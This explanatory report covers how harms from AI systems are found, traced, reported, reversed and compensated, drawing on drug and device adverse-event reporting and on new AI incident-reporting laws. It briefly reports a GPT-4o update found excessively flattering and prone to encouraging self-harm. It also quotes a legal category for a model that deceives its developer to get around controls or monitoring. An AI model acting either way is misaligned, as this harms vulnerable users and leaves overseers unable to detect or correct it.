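# What It Would Take to Find, Trace, Reverse and Compensate Harms from AI Systems

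## What must happen after an AI system has caused harm

Remediation is everything that people and organisations do after a harm to find it, trace it, tell those affected, stop it, undo it and compensate for it. The harm may come from an artificial intelligence (AI) system such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, a driving system that crashes a car, or a screening program that reports false information about a job applicant. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm, although laws and databases define incidents differently. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

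Most work on AI safety aims to prevent harm, but few who study it expect prevention to be complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that risk management measures "will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) explains that this is because pre-release tests check for anticipated failures under controlled conditions, while real use brings unexpected attacks, behaviours and purposes.

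Little usually happens after an AI system causes harm. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined the responses to 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository, a public collection maintained by volunteers. The most common response, in 51% of cases, was a public statement from the party responsible. Some form of remedy appeared in 15%, including fines and dismissals, which give the injured person nothing. Compensation appeared in 6%. These numbers are rough, partly because a language model did much of the coding (it matched human coders on 87% of judgements about actions). The repository also relies mainly on public sources such as news articles, so it probably misses private refunds and settlements. However, news coverage favours conspicuous cases, where companies are under the most pressure to pay, so the sample may also overstate how often people are compensated.

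### The six steps

UNGP Reporting's *Remediation/Remedy*, a glossary entry for companies reporting under the United Nations principles on business and human rights, applies the word both to the process and to the outcome, and counts apologies, fines and guarantees of non-repetition among the outcomes. A narrower list is enough to follow one harm from beginning to end:

1. Find: somebody notices that harm is occurring.
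2. Trace: somebody establishes which system, which version of it and whose decision produced the harm.
3. Tell: an organisation informs the people affected.
4. Stop: whoever controls the system prevents it from doing the same to anyone else.
5. Undo: the responsible party restores the earlier state of a person's health, money or records, as far as it can.
6. Compensate: somebody pays for the loss that remains.

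Stopping, undoing and compensating for harm correspond closely to recourse, repair and reparation in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The paper treats recognition of the harm as a precondition and leaves it out of its scheme. With AI, recognition is a large part of the work, because a wrong answer on a screen may leave no trace that anyone else can see.

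A poisoning case shows how much depends on records made before harm occurs. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the treating doctors, describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He said at first that he took no medicines or supplements. Within a day he was hallucinating. Odd blood results led the doctors and a poison control service to suspect bromide, a chemical once common in sedatives. His level was 1,700 mg per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3. He did not tell the doctors until he improved that, after consulting ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide bought online and used it for three months.

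The doctors found the poisoning through blood tests, but only the patient's memory connected it to a chatbot. They had no access to his conversation log and could only infer from the dates that he had used either version 3.5 or version 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 a similar question, the reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning. That makes his account plausible, but it cannot establish what he read.

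The missing log affects the other steps too. To warn people who had received the same suggestion, somebody would need searchable conversations and a way to reach the users. To stop the suggestion, engineers would want the exact question to test a correction against, and a record of which version was running. Reversing the harm went better because doctors already had a reference range for bromide and a known treatment, mainly intravenous saline, which together with three weeks in hospital brought the man back to health. If an AI system overwrites a customer's account, there is no such reference for restoring it unless somebody kept a copy. To seek compensation, a claimant has to show what the chatbot said. When Live Science sought comment from OpenAI for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to service terms stating that the product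 is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

A saved screenshot can change the outcome of a claim for compensation. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had bought flights after a grandmother's death because the airline's chatbot said that customers could apply for a bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The policy on the airline's website did not allow this, but Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

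Investigators should not have to rely on luck. Sidhu and colleagues list the records they need an organisation to have kept, including how users interacted with the system, what actions it took and how its permissions changed. The list also covers people's decisions, such as design changes after launch, documented safeguards and who approved what. Logs of user interactions reduce privacy, since a complete record of what people ask a health chatbot is sensitive.

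### From developer to third party

Several organisations are usually involved between the making of a model and the harm it causes. The developer trains the model, and the deployer, which may be a different company, puts it to use in a product or service. The user types the question or acts on the output, and a third party may be affected without having used the system. For example, when a parent asks a chatbot about a child's medicine, the parent is the user and the child is the third party. An affected person is anyone the system harms, whether or not they used it. Xiao and colleagues found that users who had suffered harm started legal action in 84 incidents, and non-users in 27.

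Knowledge of a fault tends to stay in one part of this chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the firm that ultimately uses a system may be unaware of a risk in it. A supplier may know of the risk but not disclose it, probably for commercial confidentiality. The supplier may not know that it has created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when two suppliers' components are combined.

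Hopkins and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital where AI products from different companies interact. One company supplies software that transcribes doctors' dictation into patient records. A second supplies a model that reads those records and estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The transcription company releases an update that is better overall but worse at a few medical terms when doctors have certain accents. The sepsis estimates become less accurate, doctors respond too slowly to some high-risk patients, and several hospitals drop the sepsis product. The sepsis model's maker may not know that the transcription company exists. Each company can plausibly blame another, and the patient cannot tell which one is right.

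The power to stop a harm also depends on where the model is. A model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which its developer sets by training. The owner of a hosted model keeps this file on computers it controls, and customers send the model questions over the internet, so a single change by the owner reaches everyone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one "whose parameters are publicly available for download". Its developer can publish a corrected version, but the correction works only where the people running copies choose to install it.

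*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators then found it excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI returned to the previous version, a step called a rollback. It cannot do the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month, because there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

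The owner of a hosted model can also make it worse for everyone at once, without notice. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models and found that none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model being served was the one described in its safety documents. A deployer may therefore be relying on tests of a model that its customers no longer receive. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) likewise observes that providers can change a served model unilaterally. A deployer that runs its own downloaded copy of an open-weight model avoids this risk. Commercial hosts that serve other developers' open-weight models fall in between, since they can correct the copy they run but not anyone else's.

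### Which harms allow repair

According to Hopkins and colleagues, redress requires that the parties agree to it (or have no choice) and that it be physically, technically and legally possible. Whether it is possible depends largely on four properties of the harm.

A sudden harm happens at an identifiable time and place. When Tesla faced a lawsuit over a crash involving its autonomous driving system, one of the incidents in Xiao and colleagues' data, the company released the vehicle's logs to suggest driver error. Both sides knew which minutes were in dispute, although only Tesla held the logs at first. The bromide poisoning, by contrast, developed over three months through acne, fatigue and poor sleep, all of which have many more common causes. By the time anyone looked for a cause, the relevant conversation was long past.

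The less a harm can be reversed, the more of the burden falls on the other steps. Moffatt lost money, and repayment with interest very nearly makes up for that. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character AI for negligence after her son, who had become emotionally attached to a chatbot, died by suicide. Whatever a court finds about the cause, nobody can undo his death, and the only remaining steps are to protect other users and pay compensation.

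Redress also depends on whether anyone knows who the victims are. A Milan court ordered Google to pay €3,800 to an entrepreneur whose reputation had suffered from the search engine's autocomplete suggestions. The entrepreneur knew of the harm and could ask for redress. In another case, companies removed personal images of Australian children from training data after it emerged that the images had been collected without consent. A company can delete a child's photograph without learning whose it was, which stops one use of the picture but leaves the family uninformed.

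The last property is how the loss is spread. The death in the Character AI case was one very large loss, and a family will go to court over a loss that large. The delivery company DoorDash paid $2.5 million to settle a class action, a lawsuit that pools many people's claims, over allegedly misleading tipping practices. Few workers would sue alone over a few dollars of tips. Small losses are easy to repay once somebody has added them up, but without a pooled claim or a regulator, perhaps nobody will.

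These properties also affect who will pay. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that scholarship has neglected what follows an AI harm. Tran draws on Louis Pauly's work to sort risks by their complexity and by how long a response takes. Private insurance has worked best where the victims are easy to identify and the damage is easy to price. Diffuse harms that unfold over decades have mostly exceeded what insurers can absorb.

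### Four existing systems

Other fields have had to develop procedures for parts of this work. Product recalls let a manufacturer or regulator remove, repair or replace dangerous products that people already own. Recalls mainly stop harm, and the usual difficulty is finding the products.

Adverse-event reporting collects accounts of bad outcomes after the use of a medicine or device, whether or not the product caused them, so that investigators can find patterns too rare to notice at any one clinic. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) include such systems for AI among the policy principles in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, arguing that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious adverse outcome.

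Breach notification rules require an organisation that has exposed people's personal data to tell them, so that they can change a password, watch a bank account or otherwise protect themselves before someone misuses the information.

No-fault funds pay people who have a defined injury without requiring proof that anyone was careless. Governments have used them for vaccine injuries, where a few people suffer serious harm from a product that benefits nearly everyone else.

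### The dosing example

The dosing example is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A small company, the deployer, offers a health assistant, which is a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. It runs on a model from another company, the developer. Each month 400,000 people ask the assistant about drug doses, and each receives one answer.

When an update takes effect on 1 March, the share of answers that give a dangerously high dose rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. One in twenty people who receive such an answer is injured.

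| Each month | Before 1 March | After 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| People asking about a dose | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Dangerously high answers | 40 | 400 |
| People injured | 2 | 20 |

The update adds 18 injuries a month. Even so, only one answer in 1,000 contains the error after the update, so a staff member who tried 100 questions would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Of the 400 people who receive a dangerous answer, 380 come to no harm and have little reason to complain. The 20 injured people may go to 20 different doctors, each of whom sees one overdose and may never hear that a chatbot suggested the dose.

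## Finding unexpected harm: how drug and device reporting works

Companies usually test a drug on a few thousand people before selling it, which is too few to reveal rare harms reliably. If a reaction affects 1 person in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of including no cases.

Regulators look for signals in the adverse-event reports that arrive after a drug goes on sale. A signal is a pattern in the reports that suggests a product may be causing harm and needs investigation. The Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Denmark were the first countries to set up reporting systems, in the 1960s, according to *Pharmacists' Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*. They were responding to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The British system is called the Yellow Card scheme. In the United States, the Food and Drug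 Administration (FDA) has kept drug reports in a database called FAERS and medical device reports in another called MAUDE.

### One report, from the clinic to the regulator

Suppose a patient's liver tissue begins to die while the patient is taking a drug whose label mentions only raised liver enzymes. The doctor and the patient may choose whether to report this to the FDA or the manufacturer, but the manufacturer is required to report it. The federal rule, in eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, covers any adverse event associated with a drug "whether or not considered drug related", so nobody has to establish the cause before reporting. A company must report an event within 15 calendar days if it is both serious and unexpected, and this one is unexpected because it is more severe than anything on the label. Other events go into periodic reports, which are quarterly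 for the first three years after approval and then yearly. The company must keep its records for 10 years. It may still deny that the drug caused the harm, because a report does not count as an admission.

A valid drug report needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect product and an adverse event. The full form has fields for much more, including the dose, the dates of treatment and the lot number. Reporters can also record whether the reaction eased when the patient stopped the drug and returned when the patient restarted it, which is some of the best evidence of cause from a single case. Staff then translate the reporter's words into terms from a standard medical dictionary, MedDRA, so a computer can count differently worded accounts of the same reaction together.

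Device reporting puts duties on hospitals as well as manufacturers. The table combines the drug rule with FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* for devices.

| Who in the US | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Drug maker | Serious events that the label does not list | 15 calendar days |
| Device maker | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they recurred | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days if the danger calls for urgent action |
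| Hospital or nursing home | Deaths and serious injuries related to a device | 10 working days |
| Doctor's office or patient | Nothing, but they may report voluntarily | None |

Hospitals don't have to report a device that malfunctions without hurting anyone, so they can leave out many near misses. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, says more than 95% of MAUDE reports come from manufacturers.

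The Yellow Card scheme similarly requires companies to report, while health professionals and patients may do so voluntarily. It takes reports on drugs and devices, including software, through one website. Since June 2025, device makers in Great Britain have had 15 days to report most serious incidents, down from 30.

FDA staff review incoming reports and publish the concerns they are examining in a list called *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*. Listing a drug does not mean the agency has found that it caused the reported harm. If the evidence grows stronger, the FDA can require a new warning on the label, order the company to run a study, restrict how doctors prescribe the drug or move to withdraw its approval.

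Many device reports arrive late or incomplete. HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* describes a study of about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to the end of 2022. Manufacturers sent 71% within 30 days and 9.1% after more than 180 days, while 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* adds that, among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on low-risk devices. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports.

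The FDA also let some device makers file summaries instead of individual reports. Through one such programme, which the public could not see, companies reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions in 2017, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*. The agency announced the programme's end in 2019. It still allowed summaries through unpublished exemptions, Kenner (2026) reports in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people*, citing a new study in The BMJ. In 11% of the summaries, the manufacturer wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events uncounted.

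In March 2026 the FDA began to replace its databases with one platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). According to the FDA, the seven old databases handled about 6 million reports a year and cost about $37 million a year to run. AEMS replaced FAERS immediately, and the agency scheduled it to replace MAUDE by the end of May. Outsiders can now see reports in real time instead of quarterly. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, notes that duties to report remain the same. The change does not address harms that nobody reports.

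### The proportional reporting ratio

A raw count of reports is weak evidence of how harmful a product is, because widely used products attract more reports. Regulators often do not know how many people use a product, so they compare the kinds of harm reported for each product. The usual measure, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), divides the share of a product's reports that concern one kind of harm by the same share for all other products.

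In the dosing example, suppose a regulator runs a database of reports about health assistants. It holds 60 reports about the deployer's assistant, including 12 about overdoses, and 2,000 reports about other assistants, including 40 about overdoses.

| | Overdose | Any other problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This assistant | a = 12 | b = 48 | 60 |
| Other assistants | c = 40 | d = 1,960 | 2,000 |

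PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (12/60) / (40/2,000) = 0.20 / 0.02 = 10

The share of reports that involve overdoses is ten times as high for this assistant as for the others. A common rule, published in 2001 by staff of the British medicines regulator, treats a result as a signal if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a statistic called chi-squared is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what we would expect if overdoses made up the same share of reports for every product. Here it is about 77, so the result easily counts as a signal. It would still count with only 3 overdose reports out of 15.

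The PRR depends partly on how many reports the assistant receives about other problems, so a PRR of 10 does not mean that the assistant is ten times as dangerous. If its users sent in another 540 reports about crashes and billing, overdoses would make up 12 of 600 reports and the PRR would fall to 1. The signal would disappear, although just as many people were being injured. News coverage can raise the PRR by prompting people to report a harm they have read about. The PRR helps investigators decide what to investigate first, and they then have to read the cases.

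### How many harms go unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In each, researchers had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. The median was only a little lower, at 85%, in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs.

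Even dramatic injuries can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which sheets of skin detach from the body. Only 4% reached the national programme. Staff at one Australian centre had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions, so local habits seem to matter a great deal.

To measure the gap fairly, researchers have to account for how much of a drug people use. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared two rates for two eye medicines: reactions reported per 10,000 daily doses sold, and reactions found per 10,000 daily doses used in a study that actively monitored patients.

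If 94% of injuries go unreported, the 20 injuries a month in the dosing example produce about 1.2 reports a month. The three reports needed for a signal take two and a half months to arrive, during which the assistant injures 50 people. The 12 reports in the table take ten months. The delay depends heavily on the reporting rate. Three reports take less than a month if 82% of injuries go unreported, but seven and a half months if 98% do.

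Even 94% may be optimistic for a chatbot. A patient's chart normally lists their drugs, but the doctors in the bromide poisoning case learned of their patient's ChatGPT use only after the patient had improved. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* already lists failure to connect an event with a device among the reasons for poor reporting.

### A vaccine stopped within a year and a painkiller sold for five

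In August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. During its trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 in the comparison groups had developed intussusception, in which one section of bowel slides into the next and blocks it. The difference could easily have been chance, but officials knew to watch for the condition. By early July 1999 the national vaccine reporting system, VAERS, had received 15 reports of intussusception, and in 12 of them the symptoms had begun within a week of a dose.

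Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by then. Chance alone would have produced 14 to 16 cases in the week after a dose, so the number of reports looked unremarkable. But officials knew that VAERS received reports of only some cases, and early data from health records in California and Minnesota also suggested a risk. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors that month to suspend the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Later studies put the added risk at about one case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

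Merck sold Vioxx, a painkiller widely used for arthritis, from May 1999 to September 2004. In a trial published in 2000, 0.4% of patients taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. It withdrew Vioxx after another trial found roughly twice as many heart attacks and strokes among people taking the drug as among those taking a placebo. In 2005, David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

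Spontaneous reports could do little to reveal the heart attacks Vioxx caused, because heart attacks are common in the older people who take arthritis drugs. A doctor whose 70-year-old patient has one sees no reason to suspect the drug. The link between the vaccine and intussusception was easier to notice because intussusception is rare and followed the vaccine within days. The overdoses in the dosing example fall between these cases. They come soon after the assistant's answer, but people take too much medicine for many ordinary reasons, and a doctor may assume one of those is the cause.

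### Searching records instead of waiting for reports

In active surveillance, investigators search existing records for harm. Since 1990, the CDC has worked with several large health plans on the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which links each person's vaccinations to later diagnoses. In 2007, three years after Vioxx was withdrawn, Congress told the FDA to build something similar for drugs. That system, Sentinel, draws on insurance claims and other health records covering more than 100 million people. The insurers and health systems keep their own data. The FDA sends them a program to run on it, and they return totals.

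Health insurance records show how many people were exposed to a product, which investigators need to turn a count of injuries into a rate. An insurer knows how many of its members collected a prescription and how many later had a heart attack, whether or not any doctor suspected a connection. Investigators can then compare heart attack rates between people taking the drug and similar people who are not.

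Active surveillance finds only what somebody recorded in a usable form, a particular problem for devices. *Medical device surveillance with electronic health records (2019)* used machine learning to extract details of implants from the notes surgeons write after operations. It found that the notes and the official registry often disagreed simply because people wrote the same implant's name in different ways.

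The dosing example shows how much a denominator would help. With 400,000 people asking about doses each month, the injury rate rises from 0.5 to 5 per 100,000 after the update. If one health insurer covered a tenth of those people, the injuries in its records would rise from one every five months to about two a month, without any doctor having to file a report. However, the insurer would need to know which members had used the assistant. Insurers know who takes a drug because they pay for it, but they have no such record for a chatbot.

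### What MAUDE holds on AI-enabled devices

The FDA had authorised 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices by 5 December 2025, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026). Most of them have no adverse event reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 devices and found reports for only 36, covering 489 events, including 30 injuries and one death. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found MAUDE reports for 52 of 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903, including some without MAUDE reports. The devices without reports may be safe, but a reporting system that misses most harms would also produce few reports.

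The most detailed study, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), linked 823 devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system for identifying bacteria and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the reports. Babic and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the two are worse than the rest, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting. A remote heart-monitoring platform had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

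None of the 943 reports includes the event's location, and 73% omit whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% of device reports in general. These gaps matter more for AI than for a hip implant, because a model that works well on one hospital's patients may do badly on another's.

The report categories can also mislead. Both reports filed as deaths concerned users of the glucose monitor whose families either said the device was not involved or gave no sign that it was. Another report, filed as an injury, concerned a heart scan wrongly read as clear. The company later traced the mistake to a human analyst, so it is unclear whether the report belongs in a count of AI harms.

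A deeper problem is that MAUDE collects reports about individual patients, while many AI errors are visible only across a group. Babic and colleagues imagine a model that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the model has not necessarily malfunctioned, since it gave a 20% chance of that. But if it gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong, and no single patient's report would reveal the error. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also file quarterly updates on changes in a model's training data and conditions of use. That would help when the manufacturer knows of the change, but as they acknowledge, the manufacturer sometimes will not.

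Researchers who read the reports often cannot tell whether AI played a part. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports and found that 108 were potentially related to the AI and 148 contained too little information to judge. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes a separate analysis of 266 events. Of these, 82% involved problems acquiring the data the AI needed, and only 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithms. Patients were harmed in 16% of the events, and human factors, such as how people used the device, were proportionally more common in those.

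TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, illustrates why such reports are hard to interpret. The FDA received eight unconfirmed reports of malfunction or injury in the about three years TruDi was on the market before its maker added AI, and at least 100 since, according to a Reuters investigation carried in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. The increase is striking and a good reason to investigate, but nobody can calculate a rate without the number of operations in each period, and surgeons may report more readily once they know a device uses AI. The company that now owns TruDi says the reports show only that the system was in the operating room, according to Babel's *Medical device manufacturers are actively integrating AI into their devices*. Two patients who had strokes have sued,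 alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries.

### What the method requires of a product

Reporting works best when every report uses the same unambiguous name for the product. *Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events (2026)* used a single FDA product code to retrieve all 8,617 reports on one type of catheter for removing blood clots. A general chatbot has no such code unless a regulator treats it as a medical device. Even when a product has a code, the code may not identify the version in use. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in healthcare, cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received software updates. Drug reports have a field for the lot number, and the equivalent for software would be the exact version that produced the answer.

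Someone also has to notice the harm. According to *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists*, many drug signals still begin with a clinician who decides that an event may be worth reporting. In the dosing example, the clinician would probably recognise an overdose, and accidental overdoses count as adverse events under the drug rule. But the report would go in under the name of the drug. It must include the dose the patient took, but it has no field for who or what recommended that dose. Twenty overdoses on different medicines would therefore appear as a slight increase for each of several drugs, and an analyst could trace them to the chatbot only if reporters happened to mention it in the narrative.

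Counting then depends on a list of harms detailed enough to distinguish kinds of failure. openFDA, the agency's public data service, lists the most frequent problem codes in device reports from late April to late August 2026, and none of those listed is specific to AI. "Computer Software Problem" appears 11,850 times, and a code meaning that no appropriate term was available appears 15,295 times. A dangerous answer from a health assistant might be filed under incorrect results or readings, which already has 156,996 entries.

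Finally, calculating a rate of harm requires knowing how many people used the product. The catheter study could rank types of complication but could not give the chance that any one operation would go wrong, because MAUDE does not record how many operations surgeons perform. *From model failure to system harm* likewise finds no denominator-based estimate of AI-related harm in healthcare. Users of a hosted chatbot are easier to count than users of a drug or an implant. The deployer in the dosing example can count its 400,000 monthly users from its own logs, and a regulator could calculate a rate if the deployer shared that number.

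## How AI incidents are found and reported today

Outside medicine, AI has no public reporting system comparable to the FDA's. Researchers and volunteers compile databases of AI incidents, mainly from news stories. A few recent laws require companies to report incidents to governments, but they cover few companies and mostly severe harms. The public rarely sees these reports.

### Databases built from the news

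The AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts reports from anyone and ranks submitters on a leaderboard to encourage more reports. The AIAAIC repository also takes public submissions, and both collections include near misses. Xiao and colleaguesDrew the 1,060 incidents they studied from AIAAIC. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that searches reputable news media for reports of AI harm. Researchers at MIT maintain an AI Incident Tracker, which sorts incidents by cause and kind of harm. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the collections may capture different types of events because they define an incident differently.

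*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the news-based databases now list thousands of incidents, but these are only a fraction of all AI harms. The databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English, while slow or widely spread harms seldom make the news. None of the databases would list the injuries in the dosing example unless somebody first connected them to the assistant.

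A rise in entries, like a rise in drug reports, may reflect wider use or more news coverage rather than a more harmful product. Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure one harm, conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They used a language model to search AIID and found two matching entries for 2024, covering two cases, and 12 for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Of those 12, six described individual people, three reported safety tests, and three were composites, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The composites probably account for nearly all the increase, so one company's decision to publish a figure can change the count far more than individual deaths do.

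They propose estimating harm and exposure separately and comparing how fast each is growing. In the dosing example, exposure stays at 400,000 people a month while injuries rise from 2 to 20, a pattern they would label "escalating". But outsiders cannot see how many users the deployer has, and nobody knows how many injuries there are.

Companies also look for incidents in their own systems. Automated filters screen questions and answers in real time, slower programs re-examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews search stored logs for patterns. Much of this screening targets content that breaks the provider's rules, so it may miss a wrong dose in an answer that looks like any other answer about medicine. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

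### Who must report, and how fast

In July 2025 only China and the European Union required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. The table covers the EU rule in *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the rules for general-purpose models and the three state laws.

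| Rule | Who must report | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | National authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | EU AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
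| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |

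Under the EU's AI Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer in the dosing example would therefore count as the provider of its health assistant, even though another company made the model.

A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
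- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 does not require providers to report near misses. A provider must report an incident as soon as it finds a reasonably likely link between its system and the harm, and no later than the deadlines in the table. It may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. Article 73 is narrower than the American drug rule, because a provider that never connects an overdose with its chatbot does not have to report it.

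Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, but it probably doesn't apply to any systems yet, because no system seems to be legally high-risk. When the EU amended the Act in July 2026, it kept Article 73's start date, as the revised dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113* show, but postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Older systems may be exempt for longer, because the high-risk requirements will cover a listed-use system already on the market in December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it later, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

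The European Commission was required to give companies guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It published a draft that September but had not published the final version by late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Under the July amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), when one company makes both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, its reports will generally go to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority.

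Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones, already have a duty to track serious incidents and report them along with possible corrective measures. As with FDA drug reports, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Companies that build on these models have no such duty. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody in the EU has to combine the reports or publish them.

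California, New York and Illinois share one definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
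- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the deception category can apply before anyone is hurt. The reports can be brief. Illinois mainly requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

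The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that other laws apply when an AI incident causes something they already cover. For example, a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. A company that sees alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell anyone if the behaviour causes nothing these laws cover.

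### The federal practices of October 2026

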